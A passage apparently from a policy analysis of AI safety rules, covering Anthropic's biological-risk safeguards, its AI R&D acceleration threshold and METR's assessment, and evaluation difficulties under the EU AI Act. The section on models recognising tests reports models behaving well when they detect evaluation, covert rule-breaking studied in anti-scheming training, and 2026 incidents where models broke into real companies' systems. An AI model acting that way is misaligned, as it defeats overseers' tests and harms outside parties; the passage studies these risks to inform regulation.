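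These measures were less burdensome than a recall. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so the main burden fell on biologists and students whose legitimate questions the filters blocked. Their limited burden is a good reason to adopt such measures on weak evidence. The companies also had a commercial reason to prefer the safeguards, which allowed them to release the models without waiting for a clearer answer.

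Neither company appears to have reversed its decision or later shown that the original model was dangerous. Anthropic did revise the measure, and by September 2025 its filters wrongly blocked harmless conversations half as often as they had when Opus 4 was released. A month later, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under its ordinary safeguards because tests could still rule out the danger, so the rule does allow at least weak models to be released without the stricter safeguards.

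When Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026, it explained why it still lacked stronger evidence about biological risk. Quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but a model passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies with human participants could provide stronger evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The safeguards stayed in place by default. Anthropic added that its uncertainty was a weak basis for persuading governments and other companies to act.

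A company can also change the rule itself, whereas the Commission cannot rewrite Article 93 to suit a case. The same revision loosened Anthropic's earlier commitment to hold back a model if it lacked adequate safeguards.

### Expected and observed acceleration

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. It applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

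A threshold that accepts forecasts allows the company to act before the change happens, rather than after it is detected. This is useful if the acceleration would leave little time to respond once it became visible. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and the company that makes it also decides how to respond to it.

Five days before the filing, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration.

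These findings show the risk of leaving the measurement to Anthropic. Anyone who relied on the August report would have thought there was more time than METR's later estimate suggests. The findings do not prove that Anthropic should have counted its threshold on observed progress as met, because faster improvement on well-specified tasks may differ from the acceleration the threshold describes.

The public cannot fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions create the same difficulty as Workday's privileged bias tests. In this case, at least, an outside evaluator saw the evidence, and a regulator could see it too without making it public.

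### When models recognise tests

Most of these rules depend on evaluations, and a test score is a surrogate endpoint for what a model will do in the world. A result that indicates danger is usually stronger evidence than a reassuring one, because a model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the testers may also have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back.

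Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best of these early-2025 models would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges.

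Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test, and the study found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

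Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a dangerous model would misbehave in 5 per cent of scenarios and a safe one in none. A run of 100 clean scenarios is then 169 times more probable with a safe model than with a dangerous one, so a regulator who began at even odds would put the probability of danger at 0.6 per cent. If the dangerous model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the same run is only 1.65 times more probable with a safe model, and the regulator should still put the probability of danger at 38 per cent. It would then take about 1,020 clean scenarios to give as much reassurance as the original 100, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

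Misbehaviour in a test might mean less than it seems to, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. The incidents of 2026 weaken that defence, because models broke into the systems of real companies, and the models' mistaken beliefs did not make the companies any better off. Soares reports that a Google model entered the systems of three companies during a test, after guessing credentials it believed were within the scope of the exercise. Anthropic's models also broke into companies' systems. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, and concluded afterwards that they had discounted evidence to the contrary.

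Testers can build scenarios from real conversations, so that a test looks like ordinary work. They can also suppress the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios, which gives a rough idea of how much misbehaviour the ordinary tests had missed. Neither method can guarantee that the model doesn't recognise the test.

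*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face breach by the UN-established Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns that agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

This is a particular problem for the EU's staged thresholds, because Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could prevent the evaluation from raising that concern, even if incident reports kept coming in. The AI Office could reduce this risk by including logs of real use and records of past breaches in the evaluation, alongside its own tests. It can already demand these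 logs and records under Article 91.
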